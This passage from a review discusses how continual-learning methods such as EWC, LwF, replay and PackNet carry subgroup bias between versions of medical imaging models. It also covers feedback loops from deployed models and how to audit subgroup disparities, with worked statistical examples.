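*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) prevents forgetting by freezing part of the network. It trains a network on one task, sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, and then freezes them. The zeroed weights are then available for training on the next task. For each task, PackNet stores a mask that records which weights to use.

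Mallya and Lazebnik started with an ImageNet network and trained it to also recognize birds, cars and flowers. Removing 75% of the weights raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 30.9%, where it stayed while the network learned the other tasks. With LwF, the error on ImageNet rose to 39.2%.

PackNet rules out backward transfer because the old task's predictions cannot change, so any disparity in them stays exactly the same, even if the new data could have corrected it. Forward transfer is still possible because each new task uses the old frozen weights as well as its own. If those weights respond strongly to a scanner marking, the new task can use that response from the start.

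Some newer methods train prompts, which are small sets of values added to the input of a network's layers, and usually leave the pretrained network unchanged. *UniPrompt-CL* (Oh and Shin, 2025) uses one pool of prompts for all layers and adds a few for each new hospital or scanner, without storing patient images. Oh and Shin found that sharing the pool helped because the model retained more old knowledge, not because it learned each new domain better. Prompts can change how a network uses its features, but if those features are biased, every later version of the model can still rely on them.

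### Bias transfer in everyday photographs

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) measured bias transfer under EWC, LwF, replay and PackNet. Their main dataset contained small photographs of 100 classes of object, divided into ten tasks of ten classes each. To bias a task, they made most photographs in half of its classes greyscale and kept most in the other half in colour. At the highest level of bias, 99% of the photographs followed this pattern.

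Every test picture existed in both colour and greyscale, which allowed a direct measure of reliance on the shortcut:

bias-flipped misclassification rate = correctly classified pictures that become wrong after the colour switch / all correctly classified pictures.

The researchers could not switch a person's gender in a photograph this way, so for experiments on faces they took the difference in accuracy between men and women within each class and averaged it over the classes.

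The two-task design paired an unbiased second task with a first task that was either unbiased or strongly biased. Only the initial training set differed, which matches the definition of inherited bias. After plain fine-tuning, the misclassification rate on the second task was 11.53% with a biased first task and 10.72% with an unbiased one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of forward transfer, but a difference of 0.8 percentage points averaged over four runs could be partly due to chance.

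At comparable settings, all the methods that prevent forgetting showed a larger difference than fine-tuning did, and the difference mostly grew as the researchers adjusted the methods towards stability. In the object photographs, accuracy on the second task was similar whether or not the first task had been biased. The extra errors after a colour switch therefore did not come from a generally worse model, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

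Lee and colleagues also reversed the design, making the first task unbiased and the second either biased or unbiased. Plain fine-tuning now transferred the most bias, and greater stability reduced the transfer. They left PackNet out of this test because its predictions for the first task cannot change.

In a sequence of ten tasks, a bias in the first task usually still raised the misclassification rate on the tenth, even though the other nine were unbiased. The effect was largest at the most stable settings. Biases could also accumulate. When a model learned five tasks in sequence with LwF, its misclassification rate on the final, unbiased task rose with the number of earlier tasks that had the colour bias.

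However, greater stability does not always increase the transfer of bias. In a three-task experiment on faces, the first task linked the label to gender and the second linked it to smiling. Under EWC and LwF, the smiling bias affected the third task more at medium stability than at high stability. Lee and colleagues suggest that a very stable model hardly learned the smiling bias, so little of it could transfer.

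Replay can fail to cancel a bias even when the new data have the opposite one. Lee and colleagues tested this with faces. In one task the young people were mostly women, and in the other mostly men. With the largest possible memory, the accuracy gap between men and women was about 3 percentage points on both tasks when the pictures were otherwise alike. When mouths were closed in the first task and slightly open in the second, the gaps were 63 and 44 points. The model seems to have recognised which task a face came from and applied that task's gender pattern.

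Images from different hospitals usually differ in many recognisable ways, so developers can't rely on opposite skews to cancel out. The planted biases in these experiments were also stronger and simpler than most shortcuts in medical images. Lee and colleagues found a similar relationship between stability and bias transfer in satellite photographs, where the type of site was correlated with the continent, but they did not test medical images.

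### Bias transfer in skin and chest images

Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-task design with medical images in *BiasPruner*, which also proposes a remedy. The diagnosis was linked to skin tone in Fitzpatrick17K, a set of skin photographs with skin-tone ratings; to age in HAM10000; and to sex in ChestX-ray14. From each dataset, they chose the four diagnoses most strongly associated with the attribute and divided them into two tasks.

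An unbiased task had 200 images for each combination of diagnosis and patient group, or 800 in all. Removing images from two of the four combinations created a biased task, in which, for example, one diagnosis was more common in light skin and the other in dark skin. The test sets were always balanced.

On the skin photographs, a biased first task lowered accuracy on the unbiased second task from 72.1% to 56.6% and raised the average accuracy gap between light and dark skin from 0.13 to 0.25. Both results come from plain fine-tuning, so bias can transfer without any protection against forgetting. The evidence about protection comes from EWC, where the gap on the second task after a biased first task was 0.11 larger with a strong penalty than with a weak one.

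Backward transfer of bias, by contrast, weakened as stability increased. When the second task was biased instead of unbiased, accuracy on the first task fell by 20.6 percentage points with weak EWC (from 67.3% to 46.7%) and by 12.7 points with strong EWC. The researchers report similar trends for HAM10000 and ChestX-ray14.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the biased tasks were also smaller. At the 50% level of bias that the paper reports, two of the four combinations had 100 images instead of 200, so the task had 600 images instead of 800. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the smaller number of images rather than the bias. A comparison with 600 balanced images would have separated the two explanations. The paper is also ambiguous about milder and stronger levels of bias, because the text describes the fraction as the share removed, while a table uses it as the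 share kept.

The replay results are also hard to interpret because Bayasi and colleagues describe the effect of memory size inconsistently. They treat a larger memory as favouring new learning in the methods, but as favouring stability in the results. The second description makes more sense, since storing more old images should reduce forgetting. With the labels reversed in one place, it is unclear whether the larger memory transferred more bias or less.

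Plain fine-tuning transferred far more bias here than in Lee and colleagues' study of object photographs. The two studies use different measures, but the amount of new data may also matter. A network has few chances to correct an early bias when it trains on only 800 new images, and Wang and Russakovsky found that biased pretraining had less effect as the fine-tuning set grew.

Bayasi and colleagues also ran the methods on all the diagnoses in each collection, without varying the bias of the first task. The results do not show a simple increase in disparity when a method prevents forgetting:

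| Training method | Age gap in true-positive rate, HAM10000 | Sex gap in true-positive rate, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| EWC | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| PackNet | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning had the largest gaps, perhaps because it forgot different diseases to different degrees in each group. Joint training is a doubtful reference in this experiment. Its accuracy should be close to the best achievable, but on ChestX-ray14 it was only 28.5%, compared with 41.7% for EWC.

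### Gaps between patient groups as a model learns new diseases

The five-step experiment by Ceccon and colleagues used larger sets of chest X-rays. They calculated the sex gap as the true-positive rate for men minus that for women, and the age gap as the rate for patients under 20 minus that for patients over 60, and averaged each gap over the diseases. These are the final results, with gaps in percentage points:

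| Training method | CheXpert AUC | Sex gap | Age gap | ChestX-ray14 AUC | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.78 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.78 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 1.6 | −11.5 |
| Replay | 0.60 | −1.3 | 6.5 | 0.60 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| LwF | 0.68 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.69 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
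| LwF with replay | 0.67 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.65 | −2.1 | −0.2 |

The sex gap changed with the method and sometimes reversed, but it never exceeded 3 points. The age gap varied more. On CheXpert, every stepwise method had a smaller age gap than joint training, but also a much lower AUC. On ChestX-ray14, joint training slightly favoured the oldest patients, while LwF and pseudo-labelling favoured the youngest by a larger margin.

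Even that comparison depends on the choice of age groups. Under joint training on ChestX-ray14, results were best for patients aged 40 to 60 and worst for those under 20, a difference of 5.3 points. The gap between the best and worst groups was 4.6 points for LwF and 4.3 for pseudo-labelling, so the stepwise methods did slightly better by this measure.

A small gap can mean that a model is poor for everyone. If its scores hardly depend on the image, it flags about the same share of sick patients in every group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) gives an example from systems that describe chest X-rays in words. One general-purpose model had the smallest gaps between racial and age groups, but its overall quality score was 16.1, less than half the best-balanced system's 34.3. A poor model can still have a large gap, as plain fine-tuning did on ChestX-ray14, where its age gap was 11.5 points.

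Averaging over diseases can also hide gaps. If a model detects pneumonia 10 percentage points more often in men and oedema 10 points more often in women, the average sex gap is zero, even though each sex is worse off for one disease. The near-zero sex gaps for pseudo-labelling could hide such differences. The table gives no margins of error, which matters most for gaps of 1 or 2 points.

Replay did badly in this experiment because of missing labels. A chest X-ray can show several diseases, but each step supplied labels only for its own diseases and treated the others as absent. A stored image might be labelled positive for pneumonia while a similar new image with pneumonia was labelled negative. This contradiction prevented the network from learning either set of diseases well. LwF and pseudo-labelling avoid much of this conflict by using the old model's scores to fill in the missing labels,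 but this also passes any errors in those scores to the new model.

Ceccon and colleagues prefer pseudo-labelling because it had the best AUC of the stepwise methods and small gaps between the sexes. Das and colleagues dispute the broader claim that preventing forgetting makes models fairer, which they attribute to several studies, including Ceccon's. In their experiment on fake faces, most methods increased unfairness over time, and disparities usually grew as accuracy fell. The number of training images from each group did not fully explain these disparities. They also criticise relying on true-positive rates alone, which ignores false alarms.

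### The inherited part of a gap and its total size

The seemingly conflicting results of Lee, Bayasi, Ceccon and their colleagues concern different quantities. Lee and Bayasi changed the bias of the first task and kept the second task the same, so their forward-transfer experiments measure the bias a model inherits. Ceccon varied only the updating method, so that experiment measures the total gap.

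The total gap can fall while the inherited part grows. Suppose that, after plain fine-tuning, a model has a 12-point gap if its initial training set was skewed and a 10-point gap if it was balanced, so the inherited part is 2 points. With EWC, the gaps might be 9 and 4 points, because the model retains more of what is needed to diagnose both groups. The total gap has fallen from 12 to 9 points, but the inherited part has grown from 2 to 5. A smaller age gap in the CheXpert experiment is therefore compatible with stronger forward transfer in the other two studies.

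Preserving what a model first learned can help or harm, depending on which data are skewed. If the first training set was skewed and the update is balanced, a weaker penalty on changing the model allows more correction. A stronger penalty protects a sound first version from a new hospital's skewed data, as it did in the backward test on skin photographs. Real datasets are often skewed in different ways at both stages, so a single penalty strength may protect one group of patients and harm another.

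Evidence from everyday photographs with planted biases gives good support for the direction of the effect. In medical images, the evidence comes mainly from the small experiment by Bayasi and colleagues, so the usual size of the effect there is unknown. Developers tend to choose the strength of the penalty or the size of the memory by average accuracy, as Lee and colleagues did when they compared the standard methods. Two settings with nearly the same average accuracy can carry different amounts of the first dataset's bias into the next version of the model.

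## How a deployed model shapes the data for its next update

Once a hospital uses a model, bias can reach the next version through the hospital's records. The model's scores influence which patients get further tests and what radiologists write in their reports. Developers later turn those test results and reports into labels for training the next version. If the first version misses more disease in one group, the records will tend to show less disease in that group. Even full retraining on those records can reproduce the error.

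*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on feedback loops, in which a deployed model influences the data used for its next update. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some continually learning systems to address these loops. In medical imaging, they can arise when doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients the model flags, when radiologists accept the model's errors, or when quality filters drop some patients' images from the update data.

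### When only flagged patients get tested

Selective verification means that a hospital confirms the diagnosis in only some patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) expresses the resulting label as

recorded label = true label × tested,

where the true label is 1 for a patient with the disease and "tested" is 1 for a patient who had the test. A sick patient who never had the test gets a label of 0, the same as a healthy one.

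In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 10%. The model's sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B. Only patients the model flags have the follow-up test, which is always right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, tested and recorded as ill | 90 | 70 |
| Missed and recorded as healthy | 10 | 30 |
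| Prevalence in the records | 9% | 7% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity measured against the records | 100% | 100% |

The records contain only cases that the model found, so its measured sensitivity is 100% in both groups, and an audit of these records shows no gap. The difference in recorded prevalence is a clue, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a real difference in disease rates. The audit can still measure how many flags are correct, because every flagged patient had the test.

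Retraining on these labels does not help the next version find the 30 missed patients in group B. The labels are correct for patients the old model flagged, but everyone else is labelled healthy. A new model that fitted these labels perfectly would flag no one the old model had missed, so the gap could persist indefinitely. A real network can't reproduce a sharp break at the old threshold. It would probably lower the scores of patients just above the threshold, and might then miss some patients the old model found. If the network can distinguish group B patients, the recorded rate of 7% can also lower their scores through the prevalence term in the earlier formula.

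The loop complicates the definition of inherited bias, which compares two initial training sets followed by the same updates. Here the update labels themselves depend on the first version. If U(I) stands for the updates that follow from initial training set I, the inherited part of the gap, including the effect of the loop, is

G(I, U(I)) − G(I′, U(I′)).

Both sides of the comparison use the same patients and update procedure, but the labels can differ. Keeping the labels fixed would leave out any bias they carry.

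### How independent detection weakens the effect

Doctors also find disease without the model, for example because a patient has symptoms or a radiologist notices something on the image. If the model's sensitivity is s and clinicians find a share d of the patients it misses, the measured sensitivity is

s / [s + d(1 − s)].

For the two invented groups, this gives:

| Missed patients whom clinicians find | Recorded prevalence, A and B | Measured sensitivity, A and B | Measured gap |
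|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% and 7.0% | 100% and 100% | 0 points |
| 20% | 9.2% and 7.6% | 98% and 92% | 6 points |
| 60% | 9.6% and 8.8% | 94% and 80% | 14 points |
| All | 10.0% and 10.0% | 90% and 70% | 20 points |

Independent detection therefore improves both the labels and the audit, but its rate may differ between groups. If clinicians find 60% of the patients the model missed in group A and only 20% in group B, the measured gap is about 2 points, although the true gap is still 20.

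### Unequal testing without a model

Clinicians may test some groups less than others even without a model. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examined what happens when developers treat untested patients as healthy. It used simulations in which each patient had ten numerical features and a known disease status.

Unequal testing did not always produce a gap in AUC between groups. In theory, if two groups have the same features and the same risk for any given set of features, a model can't tell them apart and performs equally well on both. When clinicians tested the higher-risk group less, the gap grew as more of that group's cases went unrecorded. The gap was at most 0.01 when the lower-risk group was undertested, even if the records missed nearly all of its cases, which Chang and colleagues attribute to a low-risk group having fewer cases to miss. Gaps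 also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups and testing decisions did not follow each group's actual risk. These results do not cover sensitivity at a shared threshold.

The researchers also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a collection of health records from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR. Their retrospective analysis compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including chest X-rays, although this doesn't prove that doctors tested equally ill patients unequally. X-ray orders determine who enters an image collection, so unequal ordering could affect the patient mix as well as the labels.

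### Simulations of repeated updates

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a loop driven by false alarms instead of missed disease. It used MIMIC-IV intensive care records, with no images, to predict which patients would die. If a model wrongly predicts death and doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient may die as a result, and the record then seems to confirm the prediction. The simulation therefore changed the label of a falsely flagged patient from survival to death. After each update, it reset the threshold to give a 20% false-positive rate on the available data, including the altered labels.

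With logistic regression, the AUC on unaltered test data stayed stable while the false-positive rate kept rising, because the scores shifted upwards but the ranking of patients changed little. With a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, the AUC also fell. A version trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year on data that the deployed model had influenced.

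False alarms increased fastest when each update used only the newest data, and slowest when it also included the original training data. Refitting on only the past year's data, which earlier research had recommended for adapting to change, was among the worst options. Developers trying to remove inherited bias therefore face a dilemma, because the deployed model did not influence the original labels, but the original images may be the source of the bias.

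Adam and colleagues also varied how often clinicians accepted the model's prediction, and found that the feedback loop developed more slowly when clinicians accepted fewer predictions. Letting clinicians' trust fall as false alarms rose helped with one kind of tree-based model but not with the random forest.

A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), simulated neural networks on the same intensive care records and also used data on income and credit risk. In a comparison relevant to independent detection, a network with a 20% false-positive rate, half of whose errors clinicians corrected at random, deteriorated less than a network with a 10% rate and no corrections, although both initially corrupted about the same number of labels. Raising the threshold removes only errors near it, while random corrections also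 remove errors made with high confidence. By analogy, clinicians would protect an imaging model's labels best if they found missed patients across the whole range of scores, including patients the model scored as clearly healthy.

The follow-up also found that frequent updates did more harm when developers discarded old data, and that larger networks deteriorated faster at high error rates because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its output, cannot detect the loop because hidden predictions don't influence care. Both studies assumed that only errors in one direction could change labels, and neither compared patient groups. They are evidence that the mechanism exists, but they don't show how fast a subgroup gap would grow in an imaging model.

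### When the model's warning changes the outcome

A correct prediction can also distort later data. Suppose a score identifies a patient as at high risk of an emergency admission, and a doctor's treatment prevents it. The record shows no admission, so the next model may learn that similar patients are at low risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that this effect can lead to miscalibration when a new score simply replaces one already in use.

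A Scottish risk score based on health records may have influenced the data for its own update. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see version 3 of the score, and might have acted on it, when developers built version 4. A deployed model can also change the data for models of other outcomes. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, which summarises a Mount Sinai study, explains that a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, and so changes the data for a later model of mortality.

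An imaging model that predicts future disease could have the same problem. It matters less for a model that detects existing disease, since treatment after the scan doesn't change what the patient had at the time.

### Agreement between clinicians and the model

Labels can repeat the model's errors even when a radiologist reads every image. Suppose radiologists working alone would find 60% of the patients whom the model misses in group B, but find only 20% when they see its negative result first. The model's sensitivity in group B, measured against the radiologists' labels, then rises from 80% to 92%, although the model hasn't improved.

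*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much the apparent value of AI assistance depends on the labels used to measure it. In a controlled experiment, 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect classifier trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. Assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the collection's labels. The increase was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and not statistically significant when the reference was an independent panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

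The second comparison excluded 23 images that the panel considered indeterminate, so it had less power to detect a benefit. The panel members also often disagreed before discussing the cases. The experiment shows that a benefit measured against labels from the model's own source can shrink under an independent standard, but it doesn't show that radiologists would copy a model's errors.

A model's output enters the record more directly when AI drafts the report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a system in clinical use that places a draft in the radiologist's reporting template within seconds of the scan. If the radiologist leaves an error in the draft, software that extracts labels from the final report will extract the error too.

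*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an extreme case in which generative models learned only from the output of earlier ones. One experiment began with 216,307 radiology reports. Each new text model started from the original pretrained weights, so errors could pass between generations only through the data. By the fourth generation trained on synthetic text, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. Across the study, which also covered image-based reporting and image synthesis, the output shifted towards middle-aged men, and the rate of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%. Adding real data reduced the damage. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to a classifier whose results radiologists review, because these models wrote reports or produced images, and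 no human checked the training data in the main experiments.

Bias in the next update also depends on how a model's output is turned into a label. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found, in experiments that included non-medical image classification, that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. Systems whose outputs resembled random samples from the data tended to be more stable. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain faint shadow have the disease, and a model gives each of them a score of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.50, it labels them all healthy, whereas drawing labels at random in proportion to the scores would keep the rate at about 30%. Random diagnoses would be unacceptable in patient care, but yes-or-no decisions can leave later training data without positive labels for an uncertain minority of cases.

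### Images that never reach the update

Developers usually remove images that are blurred, incomplete or hard to label. Removing them can skew an update even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose group B has 900 healthy and 100 sick patients, and a filter removes the images of 10% of the healthy patients and 40% of the sick ones, because the disease makes a clear image harder to obtain. The remaining data cover 810 healthy and 60 sick patients, so prevalence in the data falls from 10% to 6.9%.

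Removing ambiguous cases can change the balance in the other direction. The set of knee X-rays had 25 positive and 25 negative images according to the public labels. After Baltay and colleagues excluded the indeterminate images and used the panel's diagnoses, 21 positive and 6 negative images remained, partly because the panel had relabelled five negatives as positive.

Filters that use the model's own confidence may also discard the cases that could correct the model. In the 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues tried to remove wrong labels by dropping the positive cases the model was least confident about. This worked less well than dropping positive cases at random. However, a study by He and colleagues found that combining real data with a quality filter helped preserve the variety of findings.

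### When an update adds a test that some patients lack

Unequal testing can affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a non-imaging model that predicts hospital admission from emergency department records. The original version used information such as age, vital signs and urgency three hours after arrival. The researchers simulated an update that added laboratory results, which only some patients had by then, and compared it with ordinary retraining on the old inputs.

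Each model placed the 20% of visits with the highest scores on an alert list. The results came from repeated random splits of 78,475 visits:

| Share of admitted patients on the alert list | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| All patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |

In a typical test set, the update flagged about 38 of 889 admitted patients without results, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. For each of these patients who was no longer flagged, about three more admitted patients with results were flagged, so overall detection rose. At a second hospital, the share of patients without results who were flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

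Much of the loss came from the model learning that untested patients were less likely to need admission. Adding only an indicator of whether results existed, without the results themselves, reduced the catch rate among untested patients from 18.8% to 9.6%. The indicator was accurate on average, and calibration among untested patients improved. But the update did not rank patients within that group any better, so those who needed admission lost their places to patients with results. The catch rate fell in every race, age, sex and insurance group the researchers checked. Separate thresholds for patients with and without results brought it back to 18.7%, with overall detection at 38.1%.

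Siddappa and colleagues did not simulate what would happen next. If doctors test fewer of the patients who drop off the list, the next dataset will contain even less information about them. An imaging model could have a similar problem after an update that adds a follow-up scan or biopsy result. The study tested imaging information only once, by adding the text of chest X-ray reports to a model that predicted intensive care or death. The added text did not improve AUC and caused almost no extra change in the ranking of patients without an X-ray. This may be because the researchers encoded the text in a simple way.

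### Evidence from imaging models in clinical use

Hospitals already have systems that could feed a deployed model's results into its next update. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* describes a design that continually updates a model using radiologists' corrections to its results. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* describes software that exports a model's predictions on skin slides, together with specialists' feedback, for later updates. These descriptions don't measure whether bias carries over into the updated model.

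In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe 13 weeks of clinical use at the Montreal Heart Institute. Clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports the platform returned, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Clinicians reviewed flagged cases and disagreements more often than other cases, so Kadoury and colleagues warn that agreement is a biased measure of accuracy. Retraining on the rated cases alone would leave out most patients, including many in whom both the model and the clinician might have missed disease.

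The platform can also store clinicians' edits to a model's outlines of organs or lesions for retraining. Over about seven weeks of the same period, 15.2% of the platform's jobs for analysing X-ray videos of the heart's arteries failed because the imaging study contained no suitable images, so clinicians had no model output to correct for those patients. The article reports technical performance and use, but not clinical outcomes.

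A study can measure the loop only if the model changes during follow-up. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems, including one that used information from images, for 18 to 24 months. All four kept the same design and thresholds throughout, so the study could not test the effect of retraining. Diagnostic and imaging outcomes also took weeks to arrive, so an update based on the latest complete records may leave out recent patients or treat unfinished investigations as negative.

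No published study seems to have followed an imaging classifier in clinical use through an update on labels it influenced and then measured subgroup gaps against independent diagnoses. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a perspective with examples from eye care, argues that academic medicine lacks any systematic science of retraining. To measure this feedback loop, a hospital would need to record which version of the model each clinician saw, what the clinician thought before seeing its output, and why each patient did or did not have a follow-up test. It would also need to test some patients the model had not flagged, because it can't tell from the records alone how many of them were ill.

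## Auditing one model version for subgroup disparities

An audit measures how one version of a model performs in different groups of patients. It can find a disparity, but determining whether the version inherited it requires comparing models with different histories. Few hospitals seem to audit their models routinely. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the US. The most common check was to compare a system's results with the radiology reports by hand. Automated and statistical monitoring was much rarer, and incomplete demographic records limited checks for bias.

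### Setting up the audit

Auditors need to begin with the decision the model supports, because it determines which errors matter most. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit procedure tested on artificial patient records, gives several examples. For a sepsis alarm, it prioritizes missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, since delayed treatment can kill. For a model that predicts death in hospital, a false alarm can also do serious harm by prompting premature conversations with the family about the goals of care. In imaging, a model that moves urgent scans up the queue needs a different audit from one that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist. Auditors then apply the threshold already used in the clinic. If they tune a new one on the test patients, they are no longer testing the model as the hospital uses it.

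Auditors should choose the patient groups before seeing any results, and include combinations of attributes such as sex and race. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can meet a fairness criterion for sex and fail it for race. It can also meet the criterion for each but fail it for the combination. For example, if sensitivity is 90% for White women and Black men and 70% for White men and Black women, and all four groups have the same number of sick patients, sensitivity is 80% for each sex and each race.

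The diagnoses used to check the model must come from a source it could not influence, such as biopsies, long follow-up or a panel of readers who have not seen its output. They must also cover patients the model did not flag. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends documenting how many experts labelled each image, how experienced they were, how much they disagreed and how they settled disagreements. If the experts disagree more often about one group's images, some of the model's apparent errors in that group may be errors in the labels.

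Auditors should also divide the results by scanner, view and image quality. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays and tested it on 22,281 others. These are some of their results, with 95% margins:

| Test images | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
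| Men | 13,134 | 48% ± 2 | 94% ± 0 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |
| Women | 9,127 | 46% ± 3 | 93% ± 1 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| White patients | 12,635 | 43% ± 2 | 94% ± 1 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 60% ± 6 | 89% ± 2 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Posteroanterior view | 2,960 | 59% ± 5 | 93% ± 1 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| Anteroposterior view | 16,032 | 46% ± 2 | 94% ± 0 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |

Sensitivity differed by 2 percentage points between the sexes and by 13 between the views, so an audit by sex alone would have missed the larger gap.

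For each group, the audit report should give the number of patients with and without the disease, the sensitivity, specificity and calibration with their intervals, and the share of images rejected as unreadable. Leaving out rejected images can hide a gap between groups, as in the retinal screening example.

### What each measure can miss

The table shows how AUC can hide the effect of a shared threshold. The AUCs for Black and White patients were almost the same, but the model found 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in White patients. Among images without enlarged hearts, it wrongly flagged 11% of those from Black patients and 6% of those from White patients.

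Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, can be high even when the model misses most cases of a rare disease. In one cluster of images that Bissoto and colleagues examined, the model was 89% accurate but found only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

As shown earlier, positive predictive value is lower when prevalence is lower, so it can differ between groups even when the model works equally well in both. The gap still matters to the patients who get false alarms, but it doesn't mean that the model performs worse on one group's images.

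Another common criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of every group. This is the wrong goal for diagnosis when the groups' true disease rates differ. If 10% of one group and 5% of another have the disease, a perfect model would flag 10% of the first and 5% of the second. To flag 10% of both, it would have to falsely flag about one in 19 healthy patients in the second group.

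Average calibration error can hide a range of scores in which the model is poorly calibrated, so Roy and colleagues also report the largest error in any range. They calculate the average using two ways of dividing the scores into ranges, because the choice affects the result.

Even sensitivity depends on which sick patients are in the test set. If doctors tend to diagnose one group late, that group's disease will be more advanced and easier to see. The model can then have equal sensitivity in both groups and still be worse at finding early disease in the group diagnosed late.

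### How many patients an audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients with the disease. For a sensitivity s measured on n such patients, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √[s(1 − s)/n].

With 40 positive cases and a sensitivity of 85%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 71% to 93%.

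Comparing two groups takes many more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities s₁ and s₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

patients with the disease. For 85% against 80%, that is about 900 per group. At 5% prevalence, auditors would have to test 18,000 patients from each group to find them. A gap between 90% and 70% is much easier to detect, with about 60 positive cases per group, or 1,200 patients.

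The invented model at the start had that larger gap, but only 20 sick patients in group B. Its sensitivity was 70% in group B, with an interval from 48% to 85%, and 90% in group A, with an interval from 83% to 94%. Two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as these do, though people often assume otherwise. Here the interval for the gap itself runs from about 3 to 42 points, so there is evidence of a gap, but its size is very uncertain. Auditors should therefore calculate an interval for the gap as well as for each group.

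Auditors can reduce the work by selecting known positive cases from an archive, because sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease. But the known positives include only the cases somebody found. Auditors would also have to reweight the results to the clinic's prevalence before calculating predictive values or calibration. If some patients have several images, auditors have to account for this when calculating the confidence interval, since ten X-rays of one person contain less information than single X-rays of ten people.

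Testing many groups creates false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, an average of one will be significant at the 5% level. Correcting for this further raises the number of patients needed.

Some combinations of groups are too small for any result to be conclusive, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains. Suppose a model flags half of all patients but none of the four in one group. Chance alone would produce this one time in 16. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs with a subgroup of 5 and about 95% with a subgroup of 120. The paper recommends publishing the smallest gap an audit could have detected and calling a group "unresolved" if the test finds nothing. That seems right to me, particularly for small hospitals, where the result may be "no significant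 difference" whatever the model does.

### Synthetic test patients

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage of test patients by using synthetic images. They tested five classifiers, all trained on real chest CT slices, on three sets of images. A large real set, with 71,037 slices from 746 patients, served as the reference. A small real set, with 16,761 slices from 187 patients, represented what a hospital might have. The third set had 71,037 synthetic slices with the same patient mix as the reference.

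The researchers could evaluate seven groups. Ranking them by either MCC or sensitivity gave the same order on the synthetic slices as on the reference, a rank correlation of 1.00. For the small real set, the correlation was 0.61 for MCC and 0.68 for sensitivity.

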